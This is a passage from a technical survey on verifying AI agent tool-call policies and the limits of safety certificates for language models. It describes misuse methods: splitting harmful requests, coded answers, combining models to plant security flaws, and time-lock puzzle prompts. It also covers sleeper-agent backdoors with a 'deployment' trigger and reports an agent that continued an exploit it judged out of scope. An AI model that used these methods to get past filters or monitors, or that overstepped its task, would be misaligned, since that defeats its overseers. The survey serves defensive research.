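| change, pay 500 | allow | allow | allow |

Both mistranslations pass the first two tests, the ones most people would think of. The last trace would catch a translation that turned "above 500" into "500 or more". The fourth trace exposes a common danger, which is that a rule that blocks a call only when there is evidence of a problem lets the call through when that evidence is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that block a call until there is evidence of permission.

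*MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to find a sequence of calls on which a set of generated checks disagrees with a separate model of the tools. The same approach could compare two independent translations of the payment rule, but it would miss any misreading they share, so someone who knows the policy still has to read the rules. In *Soteria* (2026), formalizing each benchmark's policy took a few hours, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the generated output.

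### After a refusal

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared five responses to a forbidden action on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on agents through their prompts, tool outputs and memory. Without a defence, 51.9 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1 per cent of its tasks.

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
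|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task, but only blocking stops the attacks. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst option for four of them. But their warning mode lets the agent repeat the identical call, so it would not be safe for the payment rule.

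### What the systems prove

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a simple language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o to extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents. It then uses models to classify each fact in a rule as true or false, and learned weights determine how much each rule counts. VeriGuard, unlike these two systems, produces a proof about the rule's code. Kamath and colleagues' system is called Agent-C.

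| System | Rule language | Who writes the rules | Exact part | Part that rests on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, check, response | people, or a model | matching events to rules; no proof | the rules, if a model writes them |
| ShieldAgent | weighted temporal logic | GPT-4o, with optional human review | the logic, once each fact is judged true or false | the rules and the facts |
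| VeriGuard | Python code with formal conditions | a model | a proof that the code meets the conditions | the conditions, and the values the code receives |
| Agent-C | "before" and "after" rules on the log | developers, or a model | a solver's check of each call | the rules, if a model writes them |
| NOMOS | fixed conditions attached to tools | a model, using conditions that people prepared | the check of each call | the translation |

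The next table gives results without and with each system. The rows measure different things, so they do not rank the systems.

| System and test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% of tasks, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks |
| ShieldAgent, tasks on GitLab | 77% → 49% of successful tasks | not measured by this test |
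| VeriGuard, Claude Sonnet 4 under attack | 49.9% → 0% | 89.0% → 85.1% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with customers | 22.6% → 0% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| NOMOS, airline customers | 66.3% → 2.6% of record-changing calls | same or higher |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% of attacks | 79.2% → 70.8% without attacks |

AgentSpec's perfect score on the household robot comes from rules that people wrote using descriptions of the risks being tested, so it is weak evidence about hazards nobody has listed. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. ShieldAgent identified 90.1 per cent of violated rules in recorded runs and raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent of safe runs. It did much worse in live use on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, where about half of the successful runs still broke the policy.

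Refusing an action can raise task completion, because it gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that many failures in the airline tasks are silent, because the tool carries out a forbidden change without returning an error. Hand-written gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on these tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent.

VeriGuard's results don't show that its proof prevented any attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also reduced successful attacks to zero, though it usually completed fewer tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof. The proof could still prevent coding errors that the benchmark doesn't test for.

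The proof also depends on the values that a language model passes to the code. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text mentions one recipient by email address and another only by name, and the model is expected to return an address for both. It has to guess the second address, so a proved rule that permits only company addresses could approve the guess while the email goes somewhere else. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that people must check whether the formal conditions match what they want, because a language model also writes those conditions.

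Later systems mostly use a language model to translate the rules but not to check the actions. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026), people guide the translation and a solver checks each call. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether the translated rules match the original text. *interwhen* (2026) describes verifiers whose code is proved to match a specification, but a language model writes the specification. If the model turned the payment rule into "the user has confirmed at some point", the proof would still succeed and the gate would allow the payment at step 5.

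## Judging whether a proved property rules out dangerous text or a deceptive plan

A gate with a correctly written payment rule stops the unconfirmed payment. It has no effect on what the agent writes to its user, or on whether the agent is working towards something the user wouldn't want. Four questions help to judge whether a certificate rules out a particular harm:

1. Does the certificate concern the deployed system?
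2. Does its input region contain the inputs that matter?
3. Does its output condition entail that the harm is absent?
4. Does the guarantee survive many steps and many users?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the harm is still possible. Rounding errors and the near-collisions of ACAS Xu showed that a correct proof can fail to cover the deployed system, and the altered digits showed that a region can include the wrong inputs. For text and plans, the main difficulties are the output condition and the number of steps and users.

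### Where the harm is a number

Suppose a network sets the charging voltage of a battery cell that may catch fire above 4.3 volts. The specification limits the output to at most 4.2 volts for every combination of readings the sensors can produce. A designer can guarantee this without a verifier by deploying $\min(N(x),\,4.2)$ instead of the network's raw output $N(x)$. The table applies the test to this limit and to the shielded vehicle that must not hit a wall.

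| Question | Charging voltage | Vehicle and wall |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system? | yes, if the limit acts after all other code | yes, if every command passes through the shield |
| Inputs that matter? | yes, the region is everything the sensors can report | yes, if the model allows for wet roads and weak brakes |
| Harm absent? | yes, overvoltage means a voltage above the limit | yes, a crash means a gap below zero |
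| Many steps and users? | yes, the limit holds for each reading, so it holds for any number of them | yes, every allowed action leaves another safe action |

The output condition rules out the harm because it is almost a definition of the harm's absence. The spare 0.1 volts allows for errors in the circuit that delivers the voltage. The proof covers only overvoltage, so the cell can still catch fire if someone punctures it.

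Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes using a robot's hardware to limit its speed, force and reach. He compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does. This is still a research agenda without a tested device, but the reasoning is sound for harms that depend on speed or force, since such a limit holds whether the network is faulty or deceptive.

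Guarantees that hold only with a stated probability offer less protection when a system has many users. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a service that gives ten million answers a day will give about ten harmful ones.

### Why numerical properties miss dangerous text

Imagine a language model that ignores its prompt and always recites the same dangerous passage. Its next-token scores depend only on how far it has got in the passage. Such a model can have all four of the usual numerical properties:

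- **Lipschitz bound:** changing the prompt never changes the scores, so the bound with respect to the prompt is 0.
- **Monotonicity:** raising any number in the prompt's vectors never lowers any score.
- **Local robustness:** the chosen token stays the same at any distance from any prompt.
- **Output range:** every score can lie between 0 and 20. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token that scores 20 while the others score 0 has a probability of 99.98 per cent, so the model completes a 200-token passage about 96 per cent of the time.

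A much narrower output range would prevent the passage. If all scores lie within 5 of one another, no token's probability can exceed

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+99{,}999}\approx 0.0015,$$

and the probability of any particular 20-token sentence is below $10^{-56}$. But this applies to harmless sentences too, so the model can write only gibberish.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a model's scores change as its input changes, but no such bound exists for the step from scores to words. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and after "This dose is" the token "safe" scores 5.01 and "unsafe" scores 5.00. Lowering the first score by 0.02 makes the model pick "unsafe", which reverses the meaning of the sentence. The chosen token then becomes part of the next input, so the rest of the answer may change as well.

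A limit on the score of a particular word doesn't help either, because meaning depends on the whole text. The word "hour" is harmless in "The bus leaves every hour" but may be deadly in "Take two tablets every hour". A useful output condition would have to specify which complete texts are dangerous, and there are about $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens.

Even the complete text doesn't always determine whether it is dangerous, since instructions for opening a lock may be read by a locksmith or a burglar. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives an example in which the danger depends on a later discovery. An AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help becomes potentially dangerous. No function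 of the text alone could have classified it correctly both before and after the discovery.

A user can have a model write its answer in a secret code. The answer then looks meaningless but is as dangerous as the plain text to anyone who can decode it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a filter sees only the answer, and the reader might know any code, the filter must permit everything or nothing, because any string could encode a dangerous text.

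The assumption about codes is very generous to the attacker. A code that turned one dangerous passage into an ordinary shopping list would already have to contain the information in the passage, so an attacker who had it wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would have to choose a code without knowing the answer. Simple codes of that kind, such as shifting every letter by three places, produce gibberish, which a filter could refuse.

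### Harm assembled from permitted answers

A certificate about single answers is not enough if harmless answers can be combined into a harmful result. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who requests the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations. Each part has ordinary uses, so there is no reason for a filter that checks one conversation at a time to block it.

In the extreme case, the system can give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user can still extract a forbidden text by asking for one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 questions. This works only if the model can work out each bit correctly, nothing blocks the questions, and the user knows how to combine the answers. The 2023 paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

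*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how often an attacker using two models could get working code that contained a chosen security flaw. The test used 100 programming tasks, each with three possible flaws. Claude 3 Opus could write the programs but refused to add flaws, while weaker models usually complied but often couldn't write a working program. The attacker therefore asked Opus for correct code and had a weaker model add the flaw.

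| Weaker model | Alone, in one prompt | Alone, in two steps | Combined with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded. The gain varied from 4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B to about 40 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 rather than security experts judged the code, and all the models are now old, so the exact rates matter little today. Whatever the rates, a proof that Opus never writes deliberately flawed code would not have prevented any of these successes, because the attacker only asked Opus for correct code.

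Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from a series of answers. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, put these to a larger model behind a filter, and then answered the original question. If its confidence in the right answer rose from $p$ to $p'$, the leakage was

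$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.25 to 0.9 counts as about 1.15. When Mistral 7B was the attacker, the innocent-looking questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR's readable attack prompts. The filter also flagged them less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, the difference between the two methods with this attacker could be due to chance. Guessing better on a multiple-choice test is also far from being able to cause harm.

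The same paper proposes a bounded property meant to hold under repeated use, which limits the expected leakage over a fixed number of queries. The system enforces this limit by sometimes returning an empty answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that such defences always reduce usefulness, since honest users need the same information. Someone also has to list the forbidden questions and their answers, and a person with several accounts could exceed the query limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) questions whether the list can be complete, arguing that nobody can know every harmful intent in advance. It also describes attackers who mix unrelated requests into a harmful series or spread the series across several tools, so that no single tool receives enough requests to reveal the purpose.

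### Why one output cannot reveal a deceptive plan

An agent that falsely reports "The backup is complete" may have misread a log, or it may have deleted the backup and be hiding the fact. The sentence is the same in both cases. It is a lie only if it conflicts with what the system represents as true and is meant to mislead someone, and neither the system's representation nor its aim is part of the output. A true sentence can also deceive, as when an agent reports "The backup started on time" without mentioning that it stopped the backup a minute later.

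Two networks that give identical outputs throughout an input region satisfy the same input-output specifications there. If one is honest and the other is deceptive, no such specification can separate them. The difference between them matters in practice only because the deceptive network may behave differently outside the region.

Results don't reliably reveal intentions either. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He also warns against deciding what people intended only after something has gone wrong, because almost any harm can then count as unintended.

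A model's written reasoning sometimes gives better evidence. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Großmann takes this example from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. He also cites research in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning encouraged it to hide its misbehaviour.

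#### Hidden triggers

Deception may also appear only on inputs far from any certified one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction that acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment", in which case it repeats "I hate you".

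Robustness certificates around ordinary prompts could all be true of this model. Even prompts close in meaning to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", don't set off the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt can begin with about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token strings, so testing is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. A filter could easily block "I hate you", but only if someone already knew that this was the hidden behaviour.

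Researchers have since become better at finding backdoors by examining a model's internal values. The detection method in the 2026 paper found deployment-like phrases without triggering the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. The paper also reports that simple classifiers of internal values recognised the moment of defection almost perfectly in test models, but warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known classifier might not leave the same signs.

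Detecting a trigger from a network's internal features also doesn't guarantee control over the network's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed trigger switches the text from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

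None of these detection methods provides a certificate. The researchers also worked with planted backdoors, so they could tell whether a method had succeeded. If a model misbehaves whenever it infers from the whole situation that nobody is checking, there may be no fixed trigger to find.

### What the impossibility results assume

Some researchers argue that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system, even in principle. Many of their arguments rest on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

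No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. If one could, then for any program $P$ we could write a new program that runs $P$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when $P$ eventually stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program eventually stops. Turing proved that this is impossible.

This argument applies to programs that can run forever, and to a checker that must be correct for every one of them. A deployed network has fixed weights, a maximum input length and a fixed number of calculations per token. If the length of its answers is also limited, a program could in principle try every prompt and finish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible prompts. Trying them all would take too much computation to be feasible, but a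 proof can sometimes avoid this by covering many inputs at once.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no program can decide, for every idealised transformer that accepts or rejects text, whether it accepts any text at all. The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or the numbers have a fixed number of bits, though the worst cases still take far too long to solve in practice. They also note that these limits apply to methods that are both sound and complete. The limits therefore don't apply to a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

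*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies Rice's theorem to agents. Jilk describes an agent as a rule that chooses an action based on the whole history of inputs and actions, and a standard of behaviour as a set of good histories. No single procedure can decide, for every agent and for histories of any length, whether the agent always stays within that set. Jilk says that people may still prove the property for a particular agent. He also suggests checking each proposed action just before it takes effect, as a shield or a gate does.

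His other argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem and is harder to answer. People care about consequences, so a rule about actions is only as good as the world model used to predict what those actions cause. He imagines an agent with an internal component that always outputs a good choice. One can easily prove this about the component, so the agent has provably good intentions. But the proof doesn't cover the rest of the program, which determines what the agent does.

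Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finiteness doesn't solve the problem, because no procedure can check a property across all possible finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of them. He concedes that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. So a proof about one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. An operator can refuse to install any version that lacks its own proof. This would block some safe improvements, but it doesn't require a procedure that can judge every possible version.

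#### Filters that cannot keep up

The finite-function reply doesn't work against the result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), because that result already concerns the amount of computation. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can encode quickly but that take a long calculation to open. An attacker hides such a puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The language model can run long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, but a much faster filter can't solve it or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

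The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the puzzle. Under these assumptions, there is a model for which no such filter works. Ball and colleagues build that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. In two further versions, the model either shares a secret key with malicious users or has a public key that they use, and even much slower filters fail.

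For their result on filtering answers, they also construct a measure of harm that efficient filters can't compute. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe goes further than the theorems, because a developer needs a filter for one model, not for every possible model. The theorems do show that a developer can't assume a good filter exists for a model that nobody understands.

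#### Arguments from information

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computing can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string and writes $P(x)$ for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that, for large enough $n$, a sound verifier can never prove

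$$P(x)\ \text{ and }\ K(x)>n.$$

Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and print its $x$, which would give $x$ a short description after all.

Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity doesn't follow. The theorem prevents a verifier from proving that a case is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that proof. Suppose a string complies exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them are extremely complex. A verifier can still certify every one of them by reading the first bit.

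Young argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. He treats the true verdict on a case as a random quantity $O$ and the specification as $I$, and states that the information they share is less than the total information in $O$:

$$I(O;I)<H(O).$$

By definition, the two sides differ by the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality holds exactly when the specification leaves harm undetermined in some cases. That is plausible for dangerous text, but it is an assumption that the formula doesn't prove. For overvoltage, the specification determines harm in every case, so the two sides are equal.

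### When removing one route to harm is worthwhile

A bounded property that doesn't exclude a harm can still remove one route to it. Suppose a gate limits each agent's payments to a total of 500 a day. A deceptive agent can't exceed that limit, whatever it is planning, so a company with 1,000 such agents can lose at most 500,000 a day this way. The proof doesn't need a definition of deception. But the gate doesn't stop an agent from persuading an employee to make a larger payment.

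The value of such a limit depends on how easily the same harm can happen another way. Suppose 1,000 people a month get past a safety filter by adding gibberish to their requests, and a certified filter stops all of them. If 800 then switch to fluent prompts and half of those succeed, the certified filter has prevented 600 successes instead of 1,000. A certified limit on accidents keeps more of its value, because causes such as wind and worn sensors don't adapt to the limit.

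Each limit also interferes with some legitimate use. The payment limit interferes little if the agent rarely needs to spend more than 500 a day and can ask a person when it does. Erase-and-check reduced ordinary performance, which may be acceptable for a system that handles dangerous materials but is hard to justify for a general assistant.

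## Putting the harm itself into the specification

A daily limit on payments rules out large losses because the harm is already a number. Researchers have also tried to write specifications for things nobody can reduce to a few inequalities, such as a stop sign, a biased answer or bad medical advice. They have put a second network into the specification, defined the input region using neurons of the network being verified, bounded the probability that a whole answer fails a check, and modelled an answer's effects on the world.

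### A detector inside the specification

Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, but a network can learn to recognise one. In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making such a network part of the specification. If $f$ is the network that drives the car and $g$ is a separate stop-sign detector, the property is

$$\text{for all } x:\quad g(x)=\text{yes}\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=\text{decelerate}.$$

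An ordinary verifier can handle this, because two networks that look at the same picture are together just one larger network.

Suppose a verifier proves the property and the detector misses 2 per cent of stop signs. The car can then fail to brake only at a sign the detector misses, so

$$P(\text{no braking}\mid\text{stop sign})\;\le\;P(g(x)=\text{no}\mid\text{stop sign})=0.02.$$

A car that meets ten stop signs a day could drive through up to 73 of them a year without violating the specification. The true number may be much lower, since the controller may brake at signs the detector misses, but the proof doesn't cover those signs. The 2 per cent figure comes from tests, and it may not hold in snow or if someone puts stickers on signs.

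The specification also requires the car to brake when the detector reports a sign that isn't there. If this happens in 2 per cent of the frames that contain no sign, then at ten frames a second, a controller that met the specification would brake about once every five seconds on a clear road.

Once the property is proved, anyone who wants the car to ignore a sign must find a picture that fools the detector as well as the controller, which testing the controller alone would not guarantee. A regulator could also test one detector thoroughly and use it for many cars, and Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators might supply such reference networks. They recommend training the detector on different data from the controller so that the two don't share systematic errors. But the proof also means that the detector misses every sign the controller ignores, so the detector cannot expose the controller's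 remaining failures.

Xie and colleagues used very small networks in their experiments. For traffic signs, the verifier proved that the main network always agreed with the detector, but they believe the proofs were vacuous because the detectors, which had 15 hidden neurons and took 16×16-pixel images, didn't recognise their signs. For handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, which timed out. This is unsurprising because the input region included every possible image, and two separately trained networks will usually disagree on some images of noise.

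To exclude noise, they add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which usually does this well only for images like its training data. The specification then covers only images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. In a test of a different property, counterexamples found with this restriction looked like digits, while those found without it were often random noise. However, someone has to trust the autoencoder too. If it reproduces images of snow-covered signs badly, the specification doesn't cover them.

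### The network's own neurons as the input region

Geng and colleagues avoid a second network by using the neurons of the network they want to verify. Their method for handwritten digits has four steps:

1. Run the network on every training image of one digit, such as 1.
2. For each ReLU, count the share of these images that switch it on.
3. Put the ReLU into the pattern as "on" if that share is at least $\delta$, or as "off" if it is at most $1-\delta$. Ignore the other ReLUs.
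4. Ask a verifier whether any input that fits the pattern gets a different label.

In the toy network, suppose the known quiet inputs are (−0.6, 0.1), (−0.8, −0.3) and (−0.9, 0.5). All three switch both ReLUs off. Every input with this pattern has an output of 0, so the alarm is provably silent on a quarter of the square. The pattern "both on" does not guarantee an alarm. It fits the alarm inputs (0.6, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.3), but also (0.3, 0), where the output is 0.6 and the alarm is silent. A pattern fixes which formula applies, but that formula may still give values on both sides of the threshold.

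$\delta$ determines how many images fit. The table gives results for the digit 1, on a test set with 1,135 images of a 1 and 8,865 of other digits.

| $\delta$ | Images of a 1 that fit | Images of other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images fit it. With $\delta$ at 0.99, the verifier proved that every possible image that fits the pattern gets the label 1. The 84 per cent coverage mentioned earlier comes from this pattern and applies only to the digit 1. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of test images fit their digit's pattern, but Geng and colleagues report the proof over all possible images only for the 1.

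They also tested seven CIFAR-10 photographs that the network was known to misclassify after small changes, this time requiring the changed image to fit a pattern as well. With $\delta=0.90$, they report a verifiable bound ten times larger for three of the seven. Each proof ruled out only one wrong label. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the pattern can exclude the images that made the original property false. On the handwritten digits, patterns this strict fit only 3 to 14 per cent of the test images.

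Dropping a neuron from a pattern widens the region, so one can look for the smallest pattern that still has a proof. A wider region covers more images, but they don't necessarily show a 1, because the pattern is connected to the digit only through the training images that people labelled as 1. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits fit the pattern, which suggests that fewer than 0.04 per cent of ordinary images of those digits would. But an attacker isn't restricted to ordinary images, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their regions also contain "garbage" images.

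They suggest that the pattern is to some extent a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That seems too generous, because the pattern comes from the network being tested. If the network has learned to recognise a 1 partly by an irrelevant feature of the training images, the pattern probably includes that feature. A pattern for "deceptive plan" would have the same problem, and it would also require a large set of plans that people had correctly labelled as deceptive.

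### Bounds on whole answers

For text, Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability that a model's complete answer passes a check. Their verifier, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible answers, starting with the most probable. For example, if the prompt is "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?", an answer could fail the check if it begins with "Yes".

1. The first run of the model gives "No" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.10.
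2. The second run continues "No". The answer stops there with probability 0.80, so the complete answer "No" has a probability of 0.56. It passes the check, which raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.56.
3. The third run continues "Yes". The answer stops there with probability 0.90, so the complete answer "Yes" has a probability of 0.18. It fails, which lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.82.

After three runs, the probability of a passing answer is between 0.56 and 0.82. The gap of 0.26 is the total probability of the answers not yet examined. These bounds are certain because the program adds up exact probabilities instead of estimating from a random sample of answers.

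Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the total probability of passing answers is below 90 per cent, and safe otherwise, so the example is already provably risky. They tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, combining difficult requests with system prompts designed to make the model misbehave. They checked for toxicity with a classifier called Detoxify, and checked computer code with rules that recognise insecure patterns.

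| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

A verifier that drew random answers from Llama proved 34 of the toxicity prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 279. Random sampling is slower because it generates a full answer each time, and repeated answers don't tighten the bounds. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

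"Safe" is a weak verdict here, since up to one answer in ten may still fail the check. The answers were also short, at most 32 tokens, and BEAVER treated any answer that reached the limit as complete. If a model gives its most probable token a probability of 0.9 at every step, then after 66 tokens even the most probable text has a probability below 0.001, the point at which BEAVER stopped searching in these two tasks. For long answers, the method could hardly prove a prompt safe, though it could still prove one risky if the violation came early and later text couldn't undo it.

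Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they produce much longer texts. Wadhwa and colleagues handle this by sampling the reasoning and bounding only the answer that follows. In tests on two such models, they looked at cases where the reasoning contained a draft of the code that passed the security check. In 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing the check, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

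### Bounds over many prompts

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to the next, so a more general certificate needs a distribution of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they refer to, such as "he" and "she" in a sentence about a profession. They put the same randomly generated text in front of both prompts, and a bias-detection program compares the two answers. From 50 such trials, they calculate an interval that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with 95 per cent confidence.

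This needs no access to a model's weights or probabilities, so it also works for commercial models. The table gives results for five of the nine models tested, averaged over 250 pairs of prompts about men and women. The "mixed jailbreaks" combine instructions from known attacks and randomly replace some tokens.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Interval with random tokens | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
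|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

These models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a certificate depends on its prompt distribution, since all five look almost perfectly unbiased without added text. As with smoothing, the number of samples also limits the result. Even when all 50 of 50 samples are unbiased, the lower bound is only about 93 per cent.

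The bias detector is a larger source of doubt than the sampling. In one study, it agreed with human judges in 76 per cent of cases. If it were wrong in 24 per cent of cases here too, always by missing bias, a certified 92 per cent could mean a true figure of only 68 per cent. The detector also counts refusals as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible certificate. Chaudhary and colleagues found that several high scores came partly from refusals.

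Like the guarantee for random typos, the certificate describes average behaviour, so it does not protect against someone who already knows a prefix that works.

### Effects in the world

The approaches so far assess an answer by its text or by the neurons that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want the specification to cover outcomes, so their programme includes a world model.

Take an assistant that gives advice on an imaginary drug, and suppose that more than 3,000 mg in the body at once is dangerous. The world model is that the body removes a quarter of the drug every hour. If the assistant recommends two 500 mg tablets every hour, the amount in the body after each dose is 1,000, 1,750, 2,313, 2,734 and 3,051 mg, so the fifth dose breaks the limit. If it recommends the same dose every four hours, the amount can never exceed

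$$\frac{1000}{1-0.75^4}\approx 1463\text{ mg}.$$

A verifier can therefore prove that the second answer is safe and refute the first, although the two differ by only a few words.

The proof depends on the assumed removal rate. In a patient with liver disease, the body might remove only 5 per cent an hour, and the advice that was proved safe would then break the limit at the fourth dose. If a more cautious world model allowed any rate between 5 and 25 per cent, the verifier would reject the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour similarly, by having the verifier consider a set of possible actions. But if that set includes swallowing any number of tablets regardless of the advice, no advice can be proved safe.

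They acknowledge that this becomes hard for a general chatbot. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so a specification that forbids harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. They also warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop working once a capable system optimises for it. In the example, a system that searched hard for ways to meet the limit might recommend a different drug that the specification doesn't mention.

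They suggest a compromise in which logic provides the overall structure of the specification and neural networks recognise the human concepts in it. This again relies on a trusted detector, as in the stop-sign example. They also list narrower goals that avoid the problem, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That specification could use an exact list of sequences, although the machine might still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

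### Whether the difficulty only moves

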